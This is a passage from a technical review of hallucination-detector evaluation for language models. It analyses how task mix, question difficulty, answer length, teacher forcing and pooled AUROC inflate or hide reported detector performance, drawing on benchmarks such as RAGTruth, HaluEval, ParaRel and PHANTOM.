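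A trained detector can show the reverse pattern. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) aligned 1,136 false phrases by their first token. Entropy jumped from 1.18 to 1.66 at that token, while a trained network's hallucination probability rose gradually, from 0.45 just before the phrase to 0.65 at its twentieth token. Some of this rise could be a selection effect, since only long phrases have a twentieth token and these may be easier to detect. Training on phrase-level labels also encourages the rise. According to *CORTEX* (2026), annotators mark whole phrases, so the neighbour of a false token is usually labelled false too, and a detector can exploit this by carrying a high score forward from one token to the next.

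Carrying scores forward does not help a detector find where a phrase begins. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the best detector for SmolLM2, a small model, was right about only 54% of the tokens it flagged as the start of a hallucination. For Mistral, adding a rule against impossible label sequences, such as a continuation label with no start label before it, raised one detector's precision on these tokens from 25% to 38%.

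### The token that a probe reads

A probe that gives one score to a whole answer often reads the activations at a single token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared probes at tokens from the end of the question to the end of the response. Probes worked best at the last token of the exact answer, such as "Paris" in "The capital city of France is Paris, on the Seine", and about equally well at the next token. The signal was also strong immediately after the prompt, and it rose again towards the end of the response without regaining its earlier peak.

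A probe can read activations just after the prompt, at the exact answer, or at the end of the response, and each choice exposes it to different nuisance variables. Just after the prompt, the only text available is the question. At the end of the response, the token's position in the response equals the response's length, so a probe could use length if the activations encode position. Reading at the exact answer avoids much of the text that follows it, but an introductory phrase still changes the answer's position. In models that reason at length before responding, the answer may also appear well before the final token.

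*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found consistent trends whether it read the final token, the token just before the exact answer or the last token of the exact answer. That supports the study's general findings, but a probe's AUROC can still depend on which token it reads.

One probe in Vazhentsev and colleagues' comparison learns a weight for each token and uses those weights to average the activations. On claims from long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.676 for SAPLMA, an earlier probe designed to read a single token. On claims made from short answers, the two were almost equal, at 0.888 and 0.886. The probes also differ in other ways, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap.

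## Do detectors recognise the topic or task instead of the error?

A probe that reads activations just after the prompt can predict errors from the question alone, because models get some kinds of question wrong more often than others. A detector may therefore reach a high AUROC by recognising the topics, question types or tasks on which a model does badly. If these affect both the detector's score and the model's error rate, they are confounders. Unlike length, they can't be mediators, because the user chooses the question before the model makes any error.

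### Three tasks in one dataset

RAGTruth contains six models' responses to 2,965 prompts across three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news stories, and data-to-text writing, which here means writing a short description of a business from its Yelp listing. The listings are in JSON, which pairs field names with values, such as 'WiFi': 'no'.

In the RAGTruth dataset, Llama 2 7B made at least one unsupported statement in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Some data-to-text errors are specific to the format. *RAGTruth* (2024) reports that about 17.7% of the hallucinated passages in this task relate to null values, which mark fields with no information.

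*ReDeEP* (2024) introduced a detector of the same name for responses based on documents. It combines two measurements at each token. P is how much selected feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training, change its prediction. E is how much selected attention heads draw on the supplied document. With weights α and β fitted to data,

score = average over tokens of (α × ΣP − β × ΣE)

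A response scores high if the model relied more on its training than on the document. On Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for perplexity and 0.59 for length-normalised entropy.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) computed ReDeEP's AUROC separately for each task. They also compared its AUROC across all tasks with that of a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else.

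| Model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | Pooled | Flag all data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.728 |

For every model, the pooled AUROC is higher than all three within-task AUROCs. The rule comes within 0.03 of the pooled AUROC without using the response or the activations.

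### Why the pooled figure is higher than its parts

The test set has 150 responses per task from each model, according to *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026). Llama 2 7B has lower error rates in the test set than in the whole dataset. Some of the classifiers that Dubanowska and colleagues tested flagged every response, so their precision equals the error rate, which is 82% for data-to-text, 35% for questions and 34% for summaries. Multiplying these rates by 150 gives the following counts of responses with errors.

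| Task | False | True | False–true pairs within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | 3,321 |
| Questions | 52 | 98 | 5,096 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | 5,049 |

Pooled AUROC compares each of the 226 false responses with each of the 224 true ones, giving 50,624 pairs. In 27% of these pairs, both responses come from the same task. In 65% of the cross-task pairs, the false response is data-to-text and the true one is not, so any score that is higher for data-to-text responses ranks the pair correctly. The reverse holds in 7% of cross-task pairs. The flagging rule therefore has an AUROC of 0.789 on cross-task pairs and 0.500 on same-task pairs. Weighted by number of pairs, these average to the reported 0.712.

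ReDeEP's overall 0.732 can be split the same way. Its three within-task figures average 0.554 when weighted by their pairs, so it must score about 0.797 on cross-task pairs. The rule scores almost the same on those pairs, so most of ReDeEP's small overall lead comes from same-task pairs. Weighting the within-task figures by cases instead gives 0.49, because more than half of the false responses are data-to-text, where ReDeEP did worst. Its 0.395 on that task is based on only 27 true responses and has a standard error of about 0.06, so a detector with no signal there could score this low by chance.

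Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to identify the JSON task from Llama 2 7B's last-layer activations, and it did so perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Any detector trained on these activations could therefore learn the task. This doesn't explain how ReDeEP separates the tasks, because ReDeEP uses attention and changes between layers instead of the raw activations. Perhaps models rely less on the source when they write from JSON, and make more errors as a result. ReDeEP would then be measuring a cause of hallucination. But if that cause also varied between responses to the same task, ReDeEP should rank those responses well too, and it did so only weakly.

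Reporting results by task reveals whether a detector recognises the task instead of the error only if the measure doesn't depend on the error rate. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, for each RAGTruth task. On Llama 2 7B's data-to-text responses, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.90. ReDeEP's F1 on these responses is lower, at 0.77, and its AUROC is 0.395, below the 0.5 expected from chance, although the F1 alone looks respectable.

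Pooling can also combine responses from models with very different error rates. On RAGTruth's question-answering task alone, these range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a detector tested on all six models' responses, about 0.10 above ReDeEP. It argues that the mixture keeps any one model family from skewing the evaluation, but the mixture also makes it easier to score well without detecting errors. Ranking responses only by their task and the model that wrote them would give an AUROC of about 0.84, based on error rates in the whole dataset. The rates in the test set differ somewhat, and the new detector may still find errors within each group, but the pooled AUROC doesn't show that it does.

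### Probes within a task and on other datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues report that simple linear probes did better than ReDeEP on each of the three tasks for Llama 2 7B, with AUROCs of 0.690 for questions, 0.656 for data-to-text and 0.638 for summaries. The AUROC for the three tasks pooled was again higher, at 0.795.

The within-task figures may be optimistic, because they come from the layer that gave the best result. In another set of runs, which used the layer that worked best on the pooled data, probes trained and tested on the same task reached only 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60. Results also varied between models. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.875 on questions but close to 0.5 on the other two tasks.

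A Llama 2 7B probe trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56. A probe trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and one trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth. A probe trained and tested on SQuAD reached 0.686, so the activations did contain some signal for SQuAD.

ReDeEP also had an AUROC of only 0.516 on SQuAD, but it had the same score in the tests within SQuAD, so transfer was not the problem. Its settings failed to transfer from RAGTruth to Dolly, however, which is another set of document-based tasks. For Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Dolly with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

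Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset. The results fit this explanation, but the labelling method also differed, since people annotated RAGTruth and Llama 3 70B judged the SQuAD answers. Some of the reported AUROCs also appear to come from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores, because several classifiers that flagged every answer have an AUROC of exactly 0.5000. A probe can rank answers correctly on a new dataset and still flag all of them if its scores are too high for the old threshold. The classifiers with near-chance AUROCs therefore failed as trained, but some of them might still have ranked the answers better than chance.

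Other researchers have also found poor transfer. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* focuses on this problem. It proposes continuing the conversation after an answer and measuring sudden changes in the model's uncertainty. The paper reports that these changes are larger after hallucinations in every domain tested, and that a detector based on them transfers better than existing ones.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

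RAGTruth's three tasks are easy to tell apart, but questions within a single task can also differ in ways that predict errors. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measure how far these differences go. Their Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) is the accuracy or AUROC of a predictor that has no access to the model whose errors it predicts. To calculate it for Llama 3 8B:

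1. Ask Llama the questions and label its answers right or wrong.
2. Convert the text of each question into a list of numbers with sBERT, a text encoder of only 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether Llama's answer was right.
4. Test the classifier on other questions. Its AUROC is the AQE.

sBERT can distinguish a question about sport from one about geography, but it is too small to store many facts. Seo and colleagues therefore treat the AQE as the part of a probe's performance that comes from general properties of the question. They compare it with a probe that reads Llama's own activations just before the answer begins, and take the difference as evidence of what Llama "knows" about its own knowledge.

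| Question set | AQE | Probe on Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, tested on new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA without comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka without yes/no and numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions in 31 domains, the encoder's AUROC approaches the probe's. Llama's accuracy is close to 0% in some domains and close to 100% in others, so the domain alone is often enough to predict whether an answer is correct. Part of this variation in accuracy comes from the labels. For "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?", the only accepted answer is physics, although Bernoulli was also a mathematician. Many correct answers to questions about fields of work therefore count as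 errors, which makes topic a source of mutual bias.

To limit this effect, Seo and colleagues trained on 15 domains and tested on the other 16. The AQE fell to 0.576 and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.703. Much of the probe's original performance therefore depended on domains it had seen. The new test still pools questions from 16 domains, which may explain why the encoder stays above chance.

The type of question has a separate effect. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right name or date. On Mintaka, Llama correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions and 55% of those whose answer was a named entity. HotpotQA's comparison questions ask for either a yes or no or a choice between two options. Removing them lowered the AQE from 0.701 to 0.554, while the probe kept an AUROC of 0.732. On Mintaka, removing yes-or-no and numerical questions lowered the AQE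 by only 0.026, so other properties of the questions must matter more there.

A single confidence score can encode less about the topic than thousands of activations can. When Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the first-token probabilities as the confidence score, the AUROC was only 0.692 on ParaRel but 0.731 on the new domains, higher than the probe's. Without the one-word instruction, the score's AUROC fell from 0.710 on ParaRel to 0.595 on the new domains, so a detector that uses a single score may still fail to transfer.

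### AUROCs do not add up

The subtraction is valid only if a probe's AUROC is roughly the sum of a contribution from the question and a contribution from the model. But AUROC can't exceed 1, so a second source of information adds less when the first already ranks most pairs correctly.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the question and the model's knowledge each provide a score that follows a normal curve, with the same spread for true and false answers, and that the two scores are independent once the label is known. Let z be the point below which a standard normal curve has an area equal to the AUROC. For the best combination of the two scores,

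z(combined)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

On the original ParaRel test, AUROCs of 0.826 for the question and 0.888 for the combination imply 0.78 for the model's contribution alone. On the new domains, 0.576 and 0.703 imply 0.69. The model's contribution is therefore smaller on the new domains by this calculation, whereas the subtraction makes it about twice as large. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information about the model when the question alone is less predictive, but the larger difference could reflect the limit on AUROC. Real scores needn't follow the simple model behind this calculation, so 0.78 and 0.69 are not reliable estimates. The comparison shows only that the subtraction can get the direction of the change wrong.

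The sBERT encoder also captures only part of the information in a question. A larger encoder might detect that a name is obscure or that a question needs several steps, which would raise the AQE and leave less to attribute to the model. On the other hand, the information sBERT extracts might overlap with Llama's knowledge. If Llama has little knowledge of minor footballers, for example, the topic of a question about one is also a sign of missing knowledge.

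### Is question difficulty a shortcut?

Seo and colleagues treat question-based prediction as a shortcut because it often fails on new data and doesn't use the model's knowledge of the particular fact. But an operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers has good reason to use the question's difficulty, as long as the detector can estimate it on new topics. The drop on new ParaRel domains suggests the probe had partly memorised which domains were hard. A detector that only recognises the task is even less useful, since the operator usually knows the task already.

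*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* shows that estimates of difficulty can save computation. The researchers used a model's certainty early in its responses to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and its certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority vote over 256 answers to every question, and generated 82% fewer tokens. However, difficulty can't help choose between answers to the same question.

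Detectors usually do better when they read the answer as well as the question, but often not by much. *DRIFT* (2026) tested one detector with activations from the question and with activations from the answer, on four benchmarks and three model families. In one test, its AUROC was 0.821 from the question and 0.890 from the answer. Across all twelve comparisons, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.07. A detector can therefore do well without checking what the model wrote, though the 0.821 is not all due to shortcuts, because question activations can reflect the model's own knowledge as well as the topic.

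### Recognising a question from training

A detector can also learn individual questions if they appear in both its training and test data. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten answers to each question. If a researcher puts each answer in the training set with probability 0.75, the chance that a question ends up on both sides is

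1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.94

When answers to the same question can appear in both the training and test sets, the detector trains on other labelled answers to nearly all the test questions. The published code for HARP, a probe on the model's final layer, splits the data this way. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to NQ-Open, HARP scored 0.810 with such a split and 0.677 when all answers to a question were kept in the same set. For the other detectors and datasets, the gain from overlapping questions ranged from less than 0.01 to about 0.12.

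Questions still differ in difficulty even when they are kept apart. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HARP had a pooled AUROC of 0.775 for Qwen2.5 7B but 0.678 for pairs of answers to the same question. Part of this gap may arise because questions that the model never answered correctly count only towards the pooled figure. On TyDiQA-GP, where each prompt includes a passage with the answer, HARP's same-question AUROC was slightly higher than its pooled AUROC (0.827 against 0.799), so question difficulty does not inflate every detector's result on every dataset.

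### When pooling hides a signal

Differences between questions can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined individual components of models' feed-forward layers. On PIQA, which offers two answers to each question about everyday physics, they chose the component that best picked out the right answer. They report that, depending on the component, its activation was either consistently higher or consistently lower for the right answer than for the wrong one. But the range of activations varied so much between questions that the values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily when pooled across questions.

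This can hide even a perfect signal. Suppose there are n questions, each with one true and one false answer. The true answer always has the higher activation, but each question has its own range and no two ranges overlap. Within questions, the activation ranks every pair correctly. The pooled AUROC is

0.5 + 1/(2n)

or 0.75 for two questions and 0.505 for a hundred. The component that Liu and colleagues studied was not perfect, and they chose it for its accuracy on the same data, so their description probably overstates how consistent it was.

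Whole domains can differ in the same way. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested scores computed from the shape of a model's activations and attention. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prewritten answers to multiplication problems, questions about the years of historical events, and problems about how often a word appeared in a list. They made false answers by changing the correct number. These are the AUROCs for the largest changes.

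| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score (how spread out the activations are) | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Attention score (how much tokens attend to themselves) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Pooling lowered these AUROCs but raised ReDeEP's on RAGTruth, where the task with the most errors also had high scores. In this experiment, as in the two-clinic simulation, the scores differed between groups for reasons that apparently had little to do with errors. Putting the scores from each domain or task on a common scale would raise the pooled AUROC here, but it would lower ReDeEP's from 0.73 to roughly its within-task average of 0.55.

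Yeats and colleagues propose a normalisation that compares each answer with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and compute the score f for each copy. With μ as the mean of these six scores and s as their standard deviation, the normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / s

With all domains pooled, this raised AUROC on the smallest errors from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score and from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score.

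The method removes the differences between questions that Liu and colleagues described, as well as those between domains. Before normalisation, the hidden score's AUROC on these small errors was 0.88 for multiplication, 0.66 for history and 0.51 for counting. Removing only the differences between domains should give a pooled AUROC near the average of these, about 0.68. Most of the rise to 0.96 must therefore come from comparing different answers to the same question.

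The comparison may work less well outside this experiment. An answer that is wrong by 1, 2 or 5 has the correct number among its altered copies, which could make the error easier to detect. The false answers also came from the researchers instead of the model. When a model makes its own mistake, it may assign the wrong number the highest probability, so that number could stand out from its neighbours just as a correct one does. The method also needs plausible alternatives, which are much easier to produce for a year or a product than for a name or a paragraph.

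## Can the form and wording of an answer give it away?

In many benchmarks, including Yeats and colleagues' test, a person or a model wrote the wrong answers on purpose. If the right and wrong answers come from different writers, or from different instructions to the same writer, they may differ in length, style and vocabulary as well as in truth. A trained detector can learn any of these differences.

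### Wrong answers written to order

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions with known answers from existing datasets and had ChatGPT write a wrong answer to each. For question answering, ChatGPT received the question, the right answer, a relevant passage and examples of four kinds of error, such as contradicting the passage or misreading the question. It wrote two wrong answers under differently structured instructions and then chose the more plausible one. Here is one item, with the question slightly reworded.

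| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which party did the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belong to? | Conservative | Labour Party |

Both answers have twelve characters, which is unusual for HaluEval. The instructions allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and ChatGPT often seems to have used the extra words. *Chainpoll* (2023), which introduced a detector of that name, rejected HaluEval as a test set partly because of this difference in length. It found that wrong answers averaged 66 characters and right ones 14, and that 90% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones had fewer than 25 characters. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.92.

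*The Illusion of Progress* mentions that wrong answers are also longer in HaluEval, and suggests a fundamental link between verbosity and hallucination. The wording of ChatGPT's instructions is a simpler explanation for the length difference in the stored answers.

A detector needs labelled examples to learn that long answers are usually false. When Li, Cheng and colleagues simply asked models whether a HaluEval answer was hallucinated, ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time and GPT-3 was right 49.2% of the time.

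### What a probe reads under teacher forcing

A model's activations at each token of an answer depend only on the prompt and the answer so far, so researchers can reconstruct them from stored text, as *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) explains. The reconstructed activations match the original ones if the model generated the text itself, but otherwise they show how the model processes words it might never have generated.

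These activations can encode the answer's length, its style and how unexpected its words are. A probe trained on HaluEval's stored answers could learn to recognise ChatGPT's deliberate falsehoods by these features. In a chatbot, the same model writes both the right and wrong answers under the same instructions, so they may not differ in these ways.

HaluEval's questions can still be used without its stored wrong answers. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model a HaluEval passage and question, lets it write its own answer, and uses the stored answers only for evaluation.

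### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, studied how much of hallucination detectors' success comes from how benchmarks are built. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and four of those detectors on two of the datasets with eleven more models. They class HaluEval, TruthfulQA and sets of medical and legal questions as teacher-forced, and RAGTruth and HaluBench (a set of questions from several fields) as live-generated. They also included a text-similarity baseline that uses no model. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

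| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT (probe on changes between layers) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (probe on one token) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI (probe on several samples) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Activation variance across samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND (trained without truth labels) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
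| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions among samples) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, not the detector from the paper *DRIFT*. They also ran it on new answers that the model wrote to HaluEval's questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is their most direct evidence, because the questions and the detector stayed the same. But the missing traces may not explain the whole drop. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than ChatGPT's invented ones, and the new answers also needed new labels.

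On RAGTruth, almost every detector scored close to chance, including DRIFT and SAPLMA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 500 RAGTruth responses as news and question answering. If they left out the data-to-text task, detectors couldn't raise their scores by recognising it, which would help explain why these scores are so far below ReDeEP's pooled AUROCs. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their main table also includes a score of 0.39 and the 0.78 for activation variance.

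On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, much better than SelfCheckGPT's 0.56. MIND and two other detectors that need no truth labels scored 0.67, which is weak but not obviously chance, although the paper describes several detectors of this kind as near chance on this dataset.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way benchmarks are built explains much of the field's reported progress. Their HaluEval results support this for the seven detectors that scored from 0.69 to 1.00. The other 15 scored between 0.43 and 0.58, so whatever traces the answers contained did not help them. Oddly, SAPLMA, a trained probe, got only 0.54 on answers that a character count separates very well. The paper also reports DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.96 in one table, 0.91 in another and 0.64 in a third. The general pattern is plausible, but the individual figures need replication.

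### Are the "live-generated" answers live?

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes each HaluBench entry as a passage, a question, an answer and a pass-or-fail label. The labels therefore apply to the stored answers, not to new ones from the twelve models. RAGTruth's labels likewise apply to responses by six earlier models. A probe that uses these labels must read text that another model wrote, which this report calls teacher forcing. Unlike HaluEval's wrong answers, RAGTruth's arose in attempts to answer correctly.

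HaluBench may also contain textual cues. The paper's prose gives a text baseline of about 0.50 on live-generated data, but its table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, higher than its 0.640 on HaluEval in the same table. The two datasets may therefore share some cues, or some real signal of error. The 0.91 on HaluBench is the best result in favour of supervised probes, but it needs a test of how well a detector could score from the answer's text alone.

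### What the text baseline measures

The text baseline doesn't provide that test, because it compares answers with the reference. It represents each text by its words, with more weight on rare ones, and computes the cosine similarity between the two:

s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The formula scores only wrong answers. If it also scored right answers, "Conservative" would get 1 because it is identical to the reference, while "Labour Party" would get 0 because it shares no words with the reference. HaluEval's instructions include a closer pair, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", but the wrong answer would still get less than 1 and so rank below the right one.

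The high score on HaluEval therefore shows that its right answers match the reference better than its wrong ones do, which is nearly true by definition. The score would be just as high if both kinds of answer had the same length, style and author. This baseline is closer to a correctness function such as ROUGE-L than to a detector, because a detector in use has no access to a reference answer.

A probe could make the same comparison if the reference were in its prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the teacher-forced datasets put the right and wrong answers side by side in this way. But Li, Cheng and colleagues gave models one answer at a time in their own HaluEval tests, so the dataset doesn't require that layout. The character counts are better evidence that the form of HaluEval's answers reveals which ones are wrong, because counting characters doesn't require knowing the right answer.

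### Hiding the question and the source

At the ICML conference in 2026, Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, presented a more direct test of what probes use. They studied detectors for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. Such a detector should check the answer against the documents. They fed prewritten answers to a model under three conditions:

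- the answer alone
- the question and the answer
- the question, the retrieved text and the answer.

One study used PHANTOM, a set of questions about company filings with the US financial regulator, to test a probe that detects hallucinations from changes in activations. With the full input visible, the probe's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.97. With only the answer visible, it achieved 80.6% of the same gain over chance. If half the answers were hallucinated, chance would be 0.50 and the probe would reach about 0.88 from the answer alone.

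A probe that is given only the answer can't check it against the source. Suppose an answer gives a company's revenue as $4 million, which matches the company's filing. If someone replaces the filing with one that lists $5 million, the answer becomes unsupported, but the probe would give it the same score because its words haven't changed.

More than 19.4% of the signal may involve the source, because an answer can both sound invented and contradict the filing, and this calculation attributes all such overlap to the answer. The remaining gain could also come partly from the question. Magata and Shimomura call PHANTOM a mixed case, not a pure artefact.

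The answer mattered even more in a set of wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to be hard to detect, where the probe did nearly as well with the answer alone as with the question and source. On TruthfulQA, whose short answers people wrote, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question improved results modestly but consistently. Controls with shuffled labels and scrambled answers indicated that the signal came from the natural wording and not from a fault in the procedure.

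### Financial answers from a single writer

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM without using a detector. Llama 3.3 70B generated both the faithful and the hallucinated answers, so differences between models can't explain the paper's findings.

| Feature | Hallucinated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 76.5 | 35.0 |
| Median length | 67 | 25 |
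| Shortest answer | 28 | 1 |
| Contains a digit | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Median overlap with the source | 0.338 | 0.545 |

At least half of the faithful answers are shorter than the shortest hallucinated one. The published quartiles imply that word count alone has an AUROC of at least about 0.69, and probably nearer 0.8. The presence of a digit would give only 0.52. These differences fit Magata and Shimomura's result, although a probe given only the answer could also have used its style or plausibility.

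Overlap is the share of three-word sequences in an answer that also occur in the source. Unlike length, it depends on the source, but it measures copying rather than support. Many faithful answers quote the source filing almost word for word, while others share fewer phrases with it than most hallucinated answers do. A detector that used a single overlap cut-off would reject these accurate paraphrases.

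How a wrong answer is produced strongly affects how much its length and wording give it away. Chen, Zhu and Wang had a model write new wrong answers in nine categories. Those with a wrong number or name averaged 47 to 52 words, while those in PHANTOM's original style and those with faulty reasoning averaged 87 to 89. The gap in mean source overlap between hallucinated and faithful answers was also much smaller in the new set, at 0.05. Small edits to a correct answer are therefore a better test of whether a detector checks facts, though they may not resemble the errors that models make on their own.

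### Can training labels remove the traces?

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a probe from relying on an answer's form. They had three small models answer questions, then added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word matched the answer's correctness. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with either word, so neither the answer nor the added word could predict the label alone.

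They trained these probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval's questions and on PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects. The table compares these probes with ordinary ones trained to predict correctness at the end of the answer.

| Model | Ordinary, TriviaQA | Matching, TriviaQA | Ordinary, HaluEval | Matching, HaluEval | Ordinary, PopQA | Matching, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
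| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

The matching probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, but the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. Bhandari and colleagues say this supports the idea that ordinary probes learn dataset-specific cues.

But the new labels don't remove those cues completely, because a probe can combine the answer's length with the added word. In the earlier example of 200 hypothetical answers, 80 of the 100 false answers were long, compared with 20 of the 100 true ones. A probe could predict a match when a short answer precedes "True" or a long one precedes "False", and a mismatch otherwise. It would be right 80% of the time using only the answer's length and the added word. The probes in the table are small neural networks, which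 can combine these two features.

The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. The improvement could therefore come from the position of the added word rather than from the labels. Training both probes at the same token would separate the two explanations.

### Detectors that read only the final answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some detectors compare several of these reasoning traces, and their developers may present them as judging the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors depend on the final answer instead. They used eight detectors, five models and four sets of problems, with ten traces per problem, and made two changes to the traces:

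- FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one.
- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer.

Neither change makes the reasoning before the answer better or worse, and each trace keeps its original label. A detector that scores the reasoning should still separate good traces from bad ones.

Several detectors failed this test. RACE, which combines the consistency of the reasoning with that of the answers, had an AUROC of 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE on graduate-level science questions with Gemma 3 27B. On an object-tracking task, it scored 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE. On mathematics problems, a version of semantic entropy scored 0.50 under FORCE for every model, but between 0.54 and 0.80 under REMOVE.

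The 0.50 is expected, because semantic entropy measures disagreement and FORCE makes all ten final answers the same. Depending on the final answer is not always a fault. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) argues that hallucination is ultimately a property of the answer, and that variations in how a model writes its reasoning can hide the signal. If an operator only wants to know whether the answer is wrong, a detector that compares answers may be the right tool. The test matters when someone claims that a detector can find faulty reasoning.

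Zollicoffer and colleagues also propose a detector, TRACT, which ignores the steps that announce the answer. On the science questions with Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.74 under both changes. But it still relies on other nuisance variables, including the number of words per step, the number of question marks, the growth of hedging language and how similar the vocabulary is across the ten traces. These may be useful warning signs, but they could change with a model's writing style. Zollicoffer and colleagues say that passing their tests does not prove that a detector checks the logic.

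### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) states that if models represented truth consistently, the representation should depend on a sentence's meaning and not on its syntax. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by changing the form of true and false statements. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to each model. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often the text's word sequences occurred in that data.

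Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUROC fell as the statements were altered to be less familiar. The same happened on three sets of exam and trivia questions, including questions that the model had answered correctly. The drop was largest for Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent for Gemma 3 4B.

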